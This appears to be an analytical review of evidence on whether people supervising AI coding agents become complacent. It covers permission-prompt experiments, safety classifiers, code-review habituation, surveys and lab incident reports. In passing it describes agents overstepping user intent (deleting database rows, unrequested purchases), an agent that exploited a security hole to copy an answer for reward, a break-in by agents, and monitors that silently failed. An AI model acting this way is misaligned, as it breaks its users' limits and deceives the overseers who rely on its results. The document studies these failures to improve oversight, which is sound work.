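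The main difficulty is getting a large enough sample. In the numerical example of an engineer with a private tool, the share of submissions with a fault rose from 1% to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that large, researchers would need about 280 submissions in each group, compared with the 24 reviews that Tufano and colleagues analysed in each condition. They could use fewer if they chose tasks hard enough that code authors often made mistakes, but people who already expect to make mistakes might respond differently to a checker.

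## An experiment and usage data on approving an AI agent's actions

The code review experiments tested people whose task was to look for faults. A developer deciding whether to let an AI agent run a command makes a quicker check, often in the middle of other work. In an experiment with more than a thousand people, most approved a clearly dangerous command that a classifier would usually have blocked. But none of them had the classifier's help, so the experiment can't show whether that help would have made them more or less careful.

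### How an agent asks

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent can read and search files freely but must ask permission before it runs a command or changes a file. The user can approve, refuse, or tell the agent not to ask again about commands of that kind. After a refusal, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) refused several requests from OpenAI's agent Codex, which then stopped asking and kept working. The developer couldn't tell whether Codex was still keeping within the limits.

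The classifier that makes these decisions in auto mode is a language model. It receives the person's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't affect the result. A fast first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reasons about those. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

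### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

For the experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did. The researchers also gave the same commands to the classifier. The published totals are enough to fill in this table:

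| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. The testers rarely caught what the classifier missed: they refused only 5% of the commands it allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If each tester had checked the classifier's decisions this carefully, the combined catch rate would have been 89.6%, barely higher than the classifier's own. Complacency about the classifier can't explain the testers' low catch rate, because they didn't have the classifier. They caught so little without it that having it could hardly have made them worse.

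Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, and the later commands were probably no harder to recognise, since the classifier's rate stayed flat. But Anthropic does not say that it assigned session lengths at random. People who click without reading get through more prompts, so careless testers may have been overrepresented among those who passed 50. Either way, habituation during the session explains only a small part of why testers approved so many dangerous commands, because they would still have approved about 83% if they had stayed as alert as they were early on.

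The testers had little reason to worry about their answers. They weren't working in their own code, and they may have assumed, correctly, that the vendor wouldn't let them do any damage. It's also unclear how well they could recognise a dangerous command. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its article but, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), as developers in its chart. Each person met only one planted command, so the results can't show whether a few people always read the prompts or many occasionally do. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands.

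Anthropic was using the article to justify a change to its own product, making auto mode the default on most plans. A later release made it the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic had been more cautious in March, when it called the classifier "arguably a regression" for anyone who approved every action carefully. But the gap between 14% and 89% is so wide that these weaknesses probably don't reverse the result for people who click through most prompts.

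People can do much better in other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated personal assistant. Over one day it attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 60% of those overreaching actions. Yan described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions overstepped, so participants had easier text to read and more reason to read it than a developer approving a line of shell code that is nearly always harmless.

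### What users approve, refuse and switch off

Usage records avoid the experiment's artificial setting, but they include no planted dangerous commands. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in its March account. The company takes the higher figure as a sign that many people approve prompts reflexively.

Someone who reads each request carefully could also approve most of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own classifier denied 90% of synthetic cases in which agents exceeded their instructions, but approves about 99% of the requests it receives in normal use. OpenAI's agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can run commands without asking, and requests approval only to go outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000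 actions at OpenAI, 720 needed approval and the classifier approved 713. The two companies' agents ask about different things, so their approval rates aren't directly comparable, but a high rate doesn't prove that nobody is reading the requests. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful or that agents behaved better.

The 39% rejection rate for plans is more informative because it suggests that developers' scrutiny depends on what they are asked to approve. A developer can judge a plan without deciphering a command, and a bad plan will waste the developer's own time.

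Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. About half of Claude Code's command-line users have written rules that approve certain commands in advance. Many of these rules are so broad that they permit almost anything. For example, a rule that allows every Python command also allows a Python script that deletes files. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's staff had written the same rule for Codex.

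The 97% therefore describes only the prompts that people still receive. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules, so the classifier adds a check for users who had switched off the prompts. For users who read every command, the classifier replaces their own review.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm that agents did in real use with manual approval and in auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

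These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 24 of which contain serious harm, and the systems flag all 24. If they flag 381 manual sessions in total and 1,000 auto mode sessions, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally dangerous. The systems might well flag more auto mode sessions, since these can run longer and include more actions. The bias could also go the other way, in which case the classifier's real advantage would be larger than it looks.

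Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so those who follow this advice will do their riskiest work under manual approval. That would raise the harm in manual sessions even if people reviewed each action well. The gap appeared at every level of severity, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't solve either problem.

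A fair version of this comparison would be valuable because it would show whether people were safer overall after adjusting to the tool, as accident records do for cars with automatic brakes. It would not show how much less careful they had become.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Besides approving an agent's commands, developers can supervise it by watching it work and stopping it when it goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which predates auto mode, found that people do more of this as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, which rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupted rose from about 5% to about 9%.

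Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and instead intervene when something needs correcting. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, says that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but more than nine in ten turns still ran without interruption.

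The change of strategy is unlikely to explain the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose that people interrupt at one fixed rate when they approve actions by hand and at another when they don't, and that both kinds of session have about the same number of turns. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9%, they would have to interrupt about 1% of turns when approving by hand and 21% when not, and a gap that large seems implausible. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks, which need more correction. And the data cover people who had signed up since September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February was starting about five a day and may have differed from other users from the start.

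People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical information or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These reasons don't suggest that people were mainly guarding against danger. Such supervision probably improves the work, but it protects against a different kind of mistake from the one in the testers' experiment. An agent that misunderstands a task can go wrong for several minutes before anyone needs to stop it, but a command that deletes a database may finish before the person has read it.

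Watching also gets harder as agents work for longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. The records show people moving from approval towards supervision, but they can't show whether supervision catches the dangerous commands people used to be asked to approve.

### Careful about code, less careful about commands

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey led by researchers at North Carolina State University, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 people who use coding agents how they check the agents' code and actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as reading files that contain passwords or running destructive commands, without close review. The figure for everyone else was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

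Approving a command without reading it may be sensible if the command is familiar and low-risk, and Wu and colleagues don't count it as a mistake in itself. The survey suggests that a developer's care over code is a poor guide to their care over commands, with one exception. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without reading them.

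People who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. This is a correlation between answers given at one time, so it can't show that giving agents more freedom made people less careful. The same people may be more relaxed about both giving freedom and reviewing actions.

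The oddest result is that 70% of developers aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more commands. Careless approval may cause incidents that people then know about, but the survey can't establish which came first.

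The association could also come from how people answer surveys, because those who tick many boxes will appear both to know of more incidents and to approve more types of action. Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and other doubtful responses, but some careless ones may remain. They argue that several other results don't fit a habit of agreeing with everything. The association is worth testing with records of what people actually approve, but it's weak evidence that knowing about incidents makes anyone less careful.

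### Larger risks with the classifier on

Nobody has measured whether people take larger risks once a classifier checks their agent's commands. For example, they might give the agent a password for a live system, set it a bigger task, or leave it running overnight. Some of this would be reasonable with a safer tool, but it would be complacency if it added more danger than the classifier could stop.

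Developers say safeguards affect what they permit. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of those asked said they were more likely to grant a permission when the agent was working in an isolated environment, and 55% when safeguards limited risky actions. One wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to watch them constantly. These are stated preferences, and a developer who allows more inside a sandbox may face no more risk than before.

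Yan's experiment comes closer to testing whether people become less or more careful when a model checks actions first. For a second group of participants, a model approved eight routine actions and left the other ten for them to decide, including all seven that overstepped. These participants approved 46% of the seven, compared with 40% in the group that decided on all 18 actions. That difference could easily be due to chance.

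A third group wrote rules in advance for categories such as spending money or deleting things, and mostly told the assistant to ask them each time. They personally approved 54% of the overstepping actions, even though their rules settled nearly a fifth of those actions without asking them. They may have felt protected by the rules and read the prompts less carefully, but Yan could not establish the reason. The assistant attempted the same 18 actions for everyone, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have given it riskier work.

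The testers' results suggest roughly how much extra risk would cancel the classifier's benefit. Manual approval let through 910 dangerous commands and the classifier let through 116. If a developer is as inattentive as the average tester, the agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands with the classifier for the same number to get through. A developer who stops 90% of dangerous commands by hand would be slightly worse off with the classifier alone, even without taking any new risks. This calculation treats all dangerous commands as equally harmful, but one mistake with an administrator's password can do more damage than eight in a scratch folder.

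Anthropic could use its own records to measure how people responded to auto mode. It made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, while large companies initially had to opt in. Anthropic could compare the two groups before and after the change to see whether people began giving their agents more access or leaving them alone for longer. Economists made the same kind of comparison between states that adopted seat belt laws at different times.

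## Field studies: repository records and surveys

Most experiments on developers lasted an hour or two, but public code repositories record real reviews, so researchers can follow the same person from their first AI-written pull request to their fiftieth. The most detailed study of this kind found that reviewers approved more and commented less as they gained experience with AI agents' code. It didn't measure the quality of the code, so the reviewers may have become less careful or may have had less to object to. In surveys, many developers worry that their reviews are too shallow, but many also say they now check AI-written code more actively.

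### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied reviews of pull requests that AI agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin submitted to open-source projects between January and July 2025. Their sample was 11,429 reviews by the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. Because the AI wrote the code and people checked it, the study concerns reviewers rather than people who write code.

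The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. They also sorted all the reviews into ten groups by how much experience the reviewer had at the time.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, by halves | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Approval rate, first and last of ten groups | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requests for changes, first and last of ten groups | 11.2% | 5.6% |
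| Comments on particular lines, per review, first and last of ten groups | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review, first and last of ten groups | 18.6 | 13.5 |
| Median hours from opening to review, by halves | 3.9 | 13.5 |

The second row shows a larger rise in the approval rate mainly because it compares the start and end of a gradual climb. That rise also depends heavily on frequent reviewers, since 173 people supplied about three quarters of the reviews. Among individual reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest did not change.

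Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because reviewers' comments fell by 22% and those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected the code as closely as before. They therefore suggest precautions such as rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals.

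The measured wait before a review starts when the agent opens the pull request, so it includes any time the request spends in a queue. Yu and colleagues think a growing backlog is the best explanation for the longer waits. The records don't show how long anyone spent reading, so a longer wait doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers took more care.

### Less care or better code

The observed fall from 1.01 to 0.79 comments per review could mean that reviewers became less careful, or that agents' pull requests contained fewer faults. Suppose the pull requests at first contained an average of 2.02 faults and reviewers commented on half of them. Comments would fall to 0.79 per review if the average dropped to 1.58 faults and reviewers still commented on half, or if the average stayed at 2.02 and reviewers commented on only 39% of them.

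Well-founded trust would also reduce inspection, since a more reliable agent needs less checking. Yu and colleagues accept that some of the reduction may be rational, but they think it is too large to be entirely so. They don't know how many faults the code contained, so they can't say how large a reduction would have been justified.

The correlation between approvals and comments also results partly from how they are measured. GitHub reviewers mark each review they submit as an approval, a request for changes or a comment. A reviewer who comments twice and then approves has an approval rate of one in three, even though they approved the only pull request they saw. If the agent needs only one round of comments next time, the approval rate rises to one in two and the number of comments per review probably falls. So the pattern could arise because agents needed less correction before their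 code was acceptable.

To help rule out other explanations, Yu and colleagues compared the agents' pull requests with ones that people had written for the same projects. Between January and June, the approval rate for human-written changes fell from 37.8% to 29.1%, while the rate for agents' changes rose until it was about 10 percentage points higher. Reviewers are therefore unlikely to have become more lenient about everything, but the same pattern would appear if the agents had improved. The comparison also pools everyone's reviews, because only 26 people had reviewed enough of the agents' code in both the earlier and the later months for the researchers to track them individually.

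They also found that agents' pull requests had not become smaller. This helps rule out size as a reason reviews might have become easier, but pull requests of the same length could still contain fewer mistakes.

Separate statistical models of individual reviewers provide the strongest evidence that better code does not explain the rise in approval. Approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and had little relation to the date. If agents had simply improved over the year, the date should have mattered more. However, a person's later reviews always have later dates, and the median reviewer supplied only 17 reviews, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate.

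Experience could also improve the agent's code, because the reviewer is often the person who gave the agent its task. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that 40.1% of agents' pull requests in their sample had no reviewer except the developer who invoked the agent. A developer who learns which tasks suit an agent, and how to describe them, will receive better pull requests and can approve more of them without becoming less careful.

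Yu and colleagues acknowledge that not measuring code quality directly is a crucial limitation. The four agents they analysed separately all received updates during 2025, so the agents' code could plausibly have improved.

### Fewer comments, but no vaguer

In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) examined the wording of 10,104 comments from the same 400 reviewers. They expected comments to become more repetitive and less specific before approval rates rose, which would have given teams an early warning. They measured how varied the vocabulary was, how unpredictable the words were, how often comments referred to particular code, and how often they contained a question or a request for action.

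None of the four measures declined as reviewers gained experience. Comments averaged 17.6 words in the earliest group and 17.5 in the latest. The drop in words per review therefore came almost entirely from reviewers writing fewer comments, so it isn't separate evidence of less effort.

This counts against the idea that reviewers' comments gradually became vague. It doesn't rule out careless approval, because reviewers who approve a change without reading it usually leave no comments for researchers to analyse. Unexpectedly, approval rates tended to change before the frequency with which comments referred to particular code, so the wording of comments would have been a poor early warning.

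The researchers did find a change with a subtler method, which converted each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Each reviewer's later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than random shuffling would produce, but reviewers changed in different directions. A classifier based on this measure distinguished early comments from late ones with a balanced accuracy of just over 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

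Yu and colleagues propose using the measure to monitor habituation, but it would probably raise many false alarms. A reviewer who spent the spring on database code and the summer on login pages would write different comments without becoming less careful. The study also reuses the original reviews, so it doesn't independently confirm that approval rises with experience.

### When a machine takes over the easy comments

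Automation was changing code review before AI agents arrived. Yu and colleagues cite Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik (2020), who found that adopting continuous integration (automatically running a project's tests on every change) changed how reviewers scrutinise code. They also cite Wessel and colleagues (2020), who found that code review bots changed how projects handle pull requests and how contributors behave.

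Changes like these needn't mean that people have become less careful. Suppose a reviewer used to write three comments on a change, about a broken test, a badly formatted line and a missing permission check. Once software reports the first two, the reviewer writes only one comment, two thirds fewer than before, but still catches the fault that matters most. If the reviewer also stops looking for missing permission checks because the tests passed, the count falls to zero and the code is less safe.

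If AI reviewers took over some of the easy comments in the projects that Yu and colleagues studied, the remaining human comments should have become more substantial on average. The follow-up found no increase in how often comments referred to particular code or asked for action, which is mild evidence against this explanation. These are crude measures of importance, though, since "rename this variable" and "check the user's permission here" both ask for action. Researchers could learn more by rating how serious each comment was and counting what the automated reviewers had already reported.

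### More pull requests with a human reviewer

Agarwal and colleagues found a trend that seems to contradict the idea that developers are becoming less careful. In their sample of public repositories, the share of merged agent pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026. By then, people were reviewing agents' code about as often as code written by other people.

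They describe this as the opposite of what Yu and colleagues found, but both results could be true. A project might stop merging agents' changes unread and ask someone to approve each one, and that person might give the fiftieth change less attention than the first. The study periods also barely overlap, because the reviews Yu and colleagues studied end in July 2025. Developers may have relaxed early in 2025 and become stricter later, but neither study followed the same reviewers into 2026.

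Agarwal and colleagues warn that their comparisons depend on who counts as an independent reviewer. A developer who asks an agent for a change and then reads it could count as one, since the agent wrote the code, or could count as an author checking their own work. Agents' code gets independent review more often than human-written code under the first definition and less often under the second. There is a good case for using the second, stricter definition to measure care, because a developer who asked for a change usually wants to see it merged.

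### Worried reviewers who think AI helps

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 people at a large multinational company, most of whom had heavy review loads. They also surveyed 2,590 developers there in July and August 2026. The response rate was about 9%, so people with strong feelings about code review may be overrepresented.

Roughly a thousand people answered a question about relying on AI when they review, and 46% of them said they worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient. But 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% said it had made them worse. These percentages are high enough that many people must have reported both the worry and the improvement.

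These opinions are compatible if the AI finds more faults than people have stopped finding. The combined catch rate would then rise while the residual catch rate fell. The survey can't show whether either change happened. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers' confidence poorly predicted whether they had found hidden defects.

Most respondents seemed to regard AI reviewers as fallible. Fifty-four percent said AI-generated comments missed some important issues at least half the time, and 89% said they had checked whether comments were valid or relevant. Checking a comment helps developers avoid accepting false alarms, but they have to search separately for faults the AI missed.

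Reviews may also have become shallower for reasons unrelated to trust, since an overloaded reviewer may skim code even while expecting it to contain mistakes. In a smaller group who compared their current work with the time before AI-assisted programming, 47% said they now more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often. Large pull requests had become more frequent for 60% and less frequent for 13%, and pressure to review quickly had become more frequent for 42% and less frequent for 13%. One interviewee said of colleagues in a rush, "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

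### Stricter in principle

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, recruited from open-source projects and through LinkedIn. More than three quarters had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Of the 200 who described a relevant change in how they review, 125 said they now check more actively, for example by running the code themselves. One respondent used to glance over AI-written tests but now examines them as closely as possible.

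Respondents also rated how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its automated tests. When the change reorganised code without altering what it does, 52.3% were likely to accept it from a human and 19.7% from an AI. Respondents were less willing to accept AI-written changes for all eight kinds of change in the survey, including documentation.

The gap may be exaggerated. In the survey, the question about human-written changes always came first, and the one about AI-written changes put more emphasis on human explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the differences as upper bounds on the effect of AI authorship. Reviewers may also describe themselves as stricter than they are, since few want to admit that they approve code without careful review.

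### Three thousand opinions

Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit discussions written by practitioners and selected 3,100 that concerned code review. A language model labelled passages in these documents, and the researchers used the labels to build a diagram of 26 factors connected by 67 relationships.

Several of the relationships explain how reviews could become shallower. A heavy workload tires reviewers and leaves them less time for each change. AI-written code also tends to look clean and conventional, which can make reviewers less careful. Reviewers who distrust the code, however, read it more closely. Practitioners disagreed about whether fully automated review makes code better or worse.

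The diagram is a useful list of possible causes, but the number of people who mention a cause is little evidence that it is real, because some of the people who wrote the posts sell review tools, and a language model may have written some of the posts. Agarwal and colleagues present the relationships as proposals for other researchers to test.

### What developers expect a security scanner to catch

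Older scanners give developers a different reason to relax. In *False negative*, Ami, Moran and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 practitioners about security scanners. The interviewees believed that a scanner should or did detect everything it claimed to cover, though they didn't expect it to detect every kind of vulnerability. Earlier research had found flaws that make scanners miss vulnerabilities they claim to cover. One interviewee admitted basing this belief on users' ratings, and only one had chosen a scanner by testing several on examples suited to the product.

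Nearly all of the developers preferred a scanner that raised many false alarms to one that missed real vulnerabilities. One engineer who worked on car sensors said, "False negative - that one is going to kill you". This makes their confidence in the tools more worrying, because someone who fears missed vulnerabilities but overestimates the scanner will check too little in the areas it claims to cover.

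Another interviewee warned that developers who see many false alarms may dismiss a new warning because it resembles one they have already dismissed. Such habituation could make a scanner less useful even if it detected more vulnerabilities.

Some interviewees accepted the scanner's gaps because their team also reviewed code by hand. Manual review covers those gaps only if reviewers look for the vulnerabilities that the scanner was supposed to find. If they assume the scanner has caught them, the vulnerabilities it missed pass both checks. Ami and colleagues didn't observe any reviews, so they can't show how often this happens.

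### From preventing faults to reacting to them

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers about security, then watched 14 of them complete programming tasks with Google's Gemini. The tasks didn't mention security, but each involved a potential weakness. In one, participants built a feature that let users update their profiles. In another, they fixed a bug that mixed up files when several people uploaded them at once.

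Bappy and colleagues report that nobody mentioned security in their first instructions to the AI, although one passage in the paper puts the number at 12 of 14. Only two participants caught security problems not mentioned in the task. One noticed that the AI had trusted the user ID in an incoming request, so anyone could have edited another person's profile. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and it pointed out a danger the participant hadn't considered.

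The researchers conclude that AI assistants move security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. Developers who used to prevent faults while writing code now have to spot them in finished code, when they may be short of time. Some interviewees recognised this in themselves, and one said, "I become lazy with AI tools".

But the study had no comparison group working without AI, so it can't show that the assistant caused anyone to overlook security. Developers often overlooked it before these tools existed, especially when nobody asked for it. One participant also said he was satisfied with the result for a research study but wouldn't have been at work. The clearest finding is that concern about security was a poor predictor of behaviour. Most participants didn't check for security even though they had just spent part of the session discussing it.

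### Where opinions and records differ

By June 2025, reviewers were approving agents' changes more readily than human-written ones, yet the people Rahman and colleagues surveyed said they were less willing to accept AI-written code. They may have overstated their caution, but stricter reviewing can also raise approval rates. For example, if 40 of 100 AI-written pull requests are good enough to merge, a reviewer who judges them all correctly approves 40%. If the reviewer starts by turning away 30 requests with vague descriptions, only five of which were good enough, they then approve 35 of the remaining 70, or 50%.

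Many reviewers say they do something like this. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 64.9% said that a vague AI-written description made them more likely to postpone or skip a review. One respondent had also started sending a single checklist instead of many line-by-line comments, which would look like a loss of interest in the records. Respondents described these practices in 2026, so their answers can't establish why approvals rose in 2025, but they show that the records have innocent explanations.

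Surveys and repository records agree more closely on workload. Developers report less thorough reviews, and the records show fewer comments and longer waits. But if overload were the whole explanation, reviewers should also have approved more human-written code, unless they were saving their attention for colleagues' code.

Surveys and records can't show that a tool made anyone less careful, because developers weren't assigned to work with or without it. Newman and colleagues found that people who used AI for review had slightly more trouble keeping up with the volume of pull requests. The interviews suggest that developers turned to AI because they were already struggling, although the AI might instead have made their work harder.

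Counting the defects found after a merge would help show whether reviewers were letting more faults through. Yu and colleagues call this the cleanest test, but their dataset doesn't include those defects. A rise could have several causes. Habituation should grow with the number of agents' pull requests a person has reviewed, and overload with the length of the queue. If polished code makes people less careful, they should miss faults from the first review.

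## Studies and case reports of machine-learning engineers and AI laboratories

Counting the faults that surface after a merge is a less reliable way to judge reviewers in machine learning, because many faults go unnoticed. A mistake in the code that trains or tests a model often makes a number slightly wrong without crashing anything. The little direct evidence on how carefully engineers check the code they write for this work consists of a few small studies, one laboratory's survey of its staff, companies' figures about their own tools, and incident reports. The incident reports describe some people who overruled correct warnings and others who relied on safeguards that weren't in place.

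### Faults that crash nothing

Suppose a laboratory tests a new model with 1,000 harmful requests, and the model complies with 60 and refuses the rest. A scoring program marks each reply as harmful or safe. An engineer has set a time limit so that one slow reply can't hold up the others, and the test records a blank for any reply that takes too long. The scoring program marks blanks as safe because they contain nothing harmful. Refusals are short and arrive in time, but harmful replies are long, and 45 of the 60 exceed the limit. The measured rate of harmful replies is therefore 1.5%, although the true rate is 6%.

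This code would probably pass an automated check. The scoring program correctly labels a known harmful reply and a known refusal, there are 1,000 results as expected, and a scanner finds no unsafe functions. If the engineer opened 50 of the 985 "safe" replies at random, they would have about a 90% chance of seeing at least one blank. But 985 "safe" replies out of 1,000 looks like a good result, so the engineer has little reason to open any.

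Even a correctly built test gives only weak evidence of safety. If a model gives no harmful replies to 1,000 requests, its true rate of harmful replies could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 per million requests, at the 95% confidence level. That upper limit applies only to requests like those in the test.

Real faults can improve a score too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which is mostly about a break-in by the company's own agents, also describes an agent that had to recreate a software package during training without seeing the original. The agent found a security hole, copied the original into its answer and received a high reward, which would have looked like progress on a chart of average scores.

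A safeguard can also fail without anyone noticing. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) reports that a classifier Anthropic relied on to intercept biological risks never ran between May 2025 and April 2026 on the system that collected feedback from contractors. About 50,000 people held 133 million conversations on that system. A setting meant for internal tests had turned off both blocking and the classifier's logs. An empty log can mean either that nobody has asked for anything dangerous or that the classifier isn't running.

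Anthropic later had a model scan the stored conversations. People then read 62 that the model had flagged as high-risk and that weren't part of deliberate testing, and found no misuse that had given an attacker practical help. Anthropic could have discovered the fault much earlier by regularly sending the classifier a message it should catch.

### Trust in charts, metrics and attacks

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about tools that help find problems in models by charting how each input affects the predictions. Participants tended to trust the tools too much and misuse them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Someone who misreads a chart may feel reassured even when it shows a problem. The results don't show whether the same people would have found more problems without the tools.

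In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) asked 30 practitioners to develop a model and found that toolkits for measuring unfairness had both good and bad effects on their work. The title refers to the worry that a developer will run the metrics, tick a box, and ignore harms that the metrics don't cover.

Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave, can offer similar reassurance. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed published cases and research and found that organizations differed in what they tested, how they tested and what they did with the results, and that the purpose was often vague. They argued that presenting red-teaming as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater", but did not measure whether engineers became less careful after a model passed.

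All of this research predates the automated audits that laboratories now run. Audit transcripts are in ordinary language, so they should be easier for engineers to interpret than charts. But an audit with 2,300 sessions produces far more text than most people will read, and its scores are much quicker to check.

### What Anthropic's staff handed over

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of its model Claude, and interviewed 53 of them. On average they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of it. They described working through problems with Claude and checking its output, especially when mistakes would have serious consequences. The answers about delegation are hard to compare, because some people may have counted only tasks that needed no checking, while others may have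 included tasks that needed a quick check.

Staff mostly delegated work that was easy to check, boring or unimportant, such as throwaway code for an experiment. They made most design decisions themselves. Some also delegated work in areas they knew little about, provided it seemed simple. This conflicts somewhat with the preference for easily checked work, because an engineer who doesn't know Linux well may misjudge both the fix and how simple the problem was. One security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way" and that a less experienced person might not have recognised as a problem.

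Many engineers described trusting Claude with harder tasks over time. One compared this to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes, then for the last part of a familiar one, and finally for the daily commute, when the engineer knew the way but followed every suggested detour without comparing it with their own route. That may be sensible with an app that is nearly always right, but automation bias would develop in the same way.

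Anthropic's records show a similar trend. In a sample of 200,000 sessions, people sent an average of 6.2 messages per session in February 2025 and 4.1 in August, although the tasks became harder. The longest run of actions that Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21. Staff may have been supervising less closely, or newer models may have needed less help.

Some interviewees worried that people who rely on Claude may lose the coding skills needed to check its work, a problem Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision." Others thought they could recover the skills if they needed them.

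The survey responses weren't anonymous, and people at a company that emphasises safety have a reason to say they check carefully. Enthusiastic users may also have been more likely to respond. The survey mainly covered a tool that writes code, so it provides little evidence about how people behave when another tool has already checked the code.

### Eight times as much code

AI-written code has spread quickly since the survey. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged into production, up from a few percent before February 2025. This figure counts lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Its leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* had asked the company to specify what such numbers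 include. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says AI writes 80% of his company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code*.

These figures are consistent with the survey, because an engineer can have Claude write all the code and still read every line. But the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Unless people now spend eight times as long on review, each line gets less human attention than before. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck.

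The company also reports that its staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over from it less often than a year earlier, and it treats this as evidence that the code works. It counts a session as successful if Claude clearly completes the task without needing corrections. But engineers who stopped noticing mistakes would also make fewer corrections, so the success rate could rise because people had become less careful. Better models probably explain most of the improvement, since they also do better on tests without a supervisor, but the measure can't separate the two causes.

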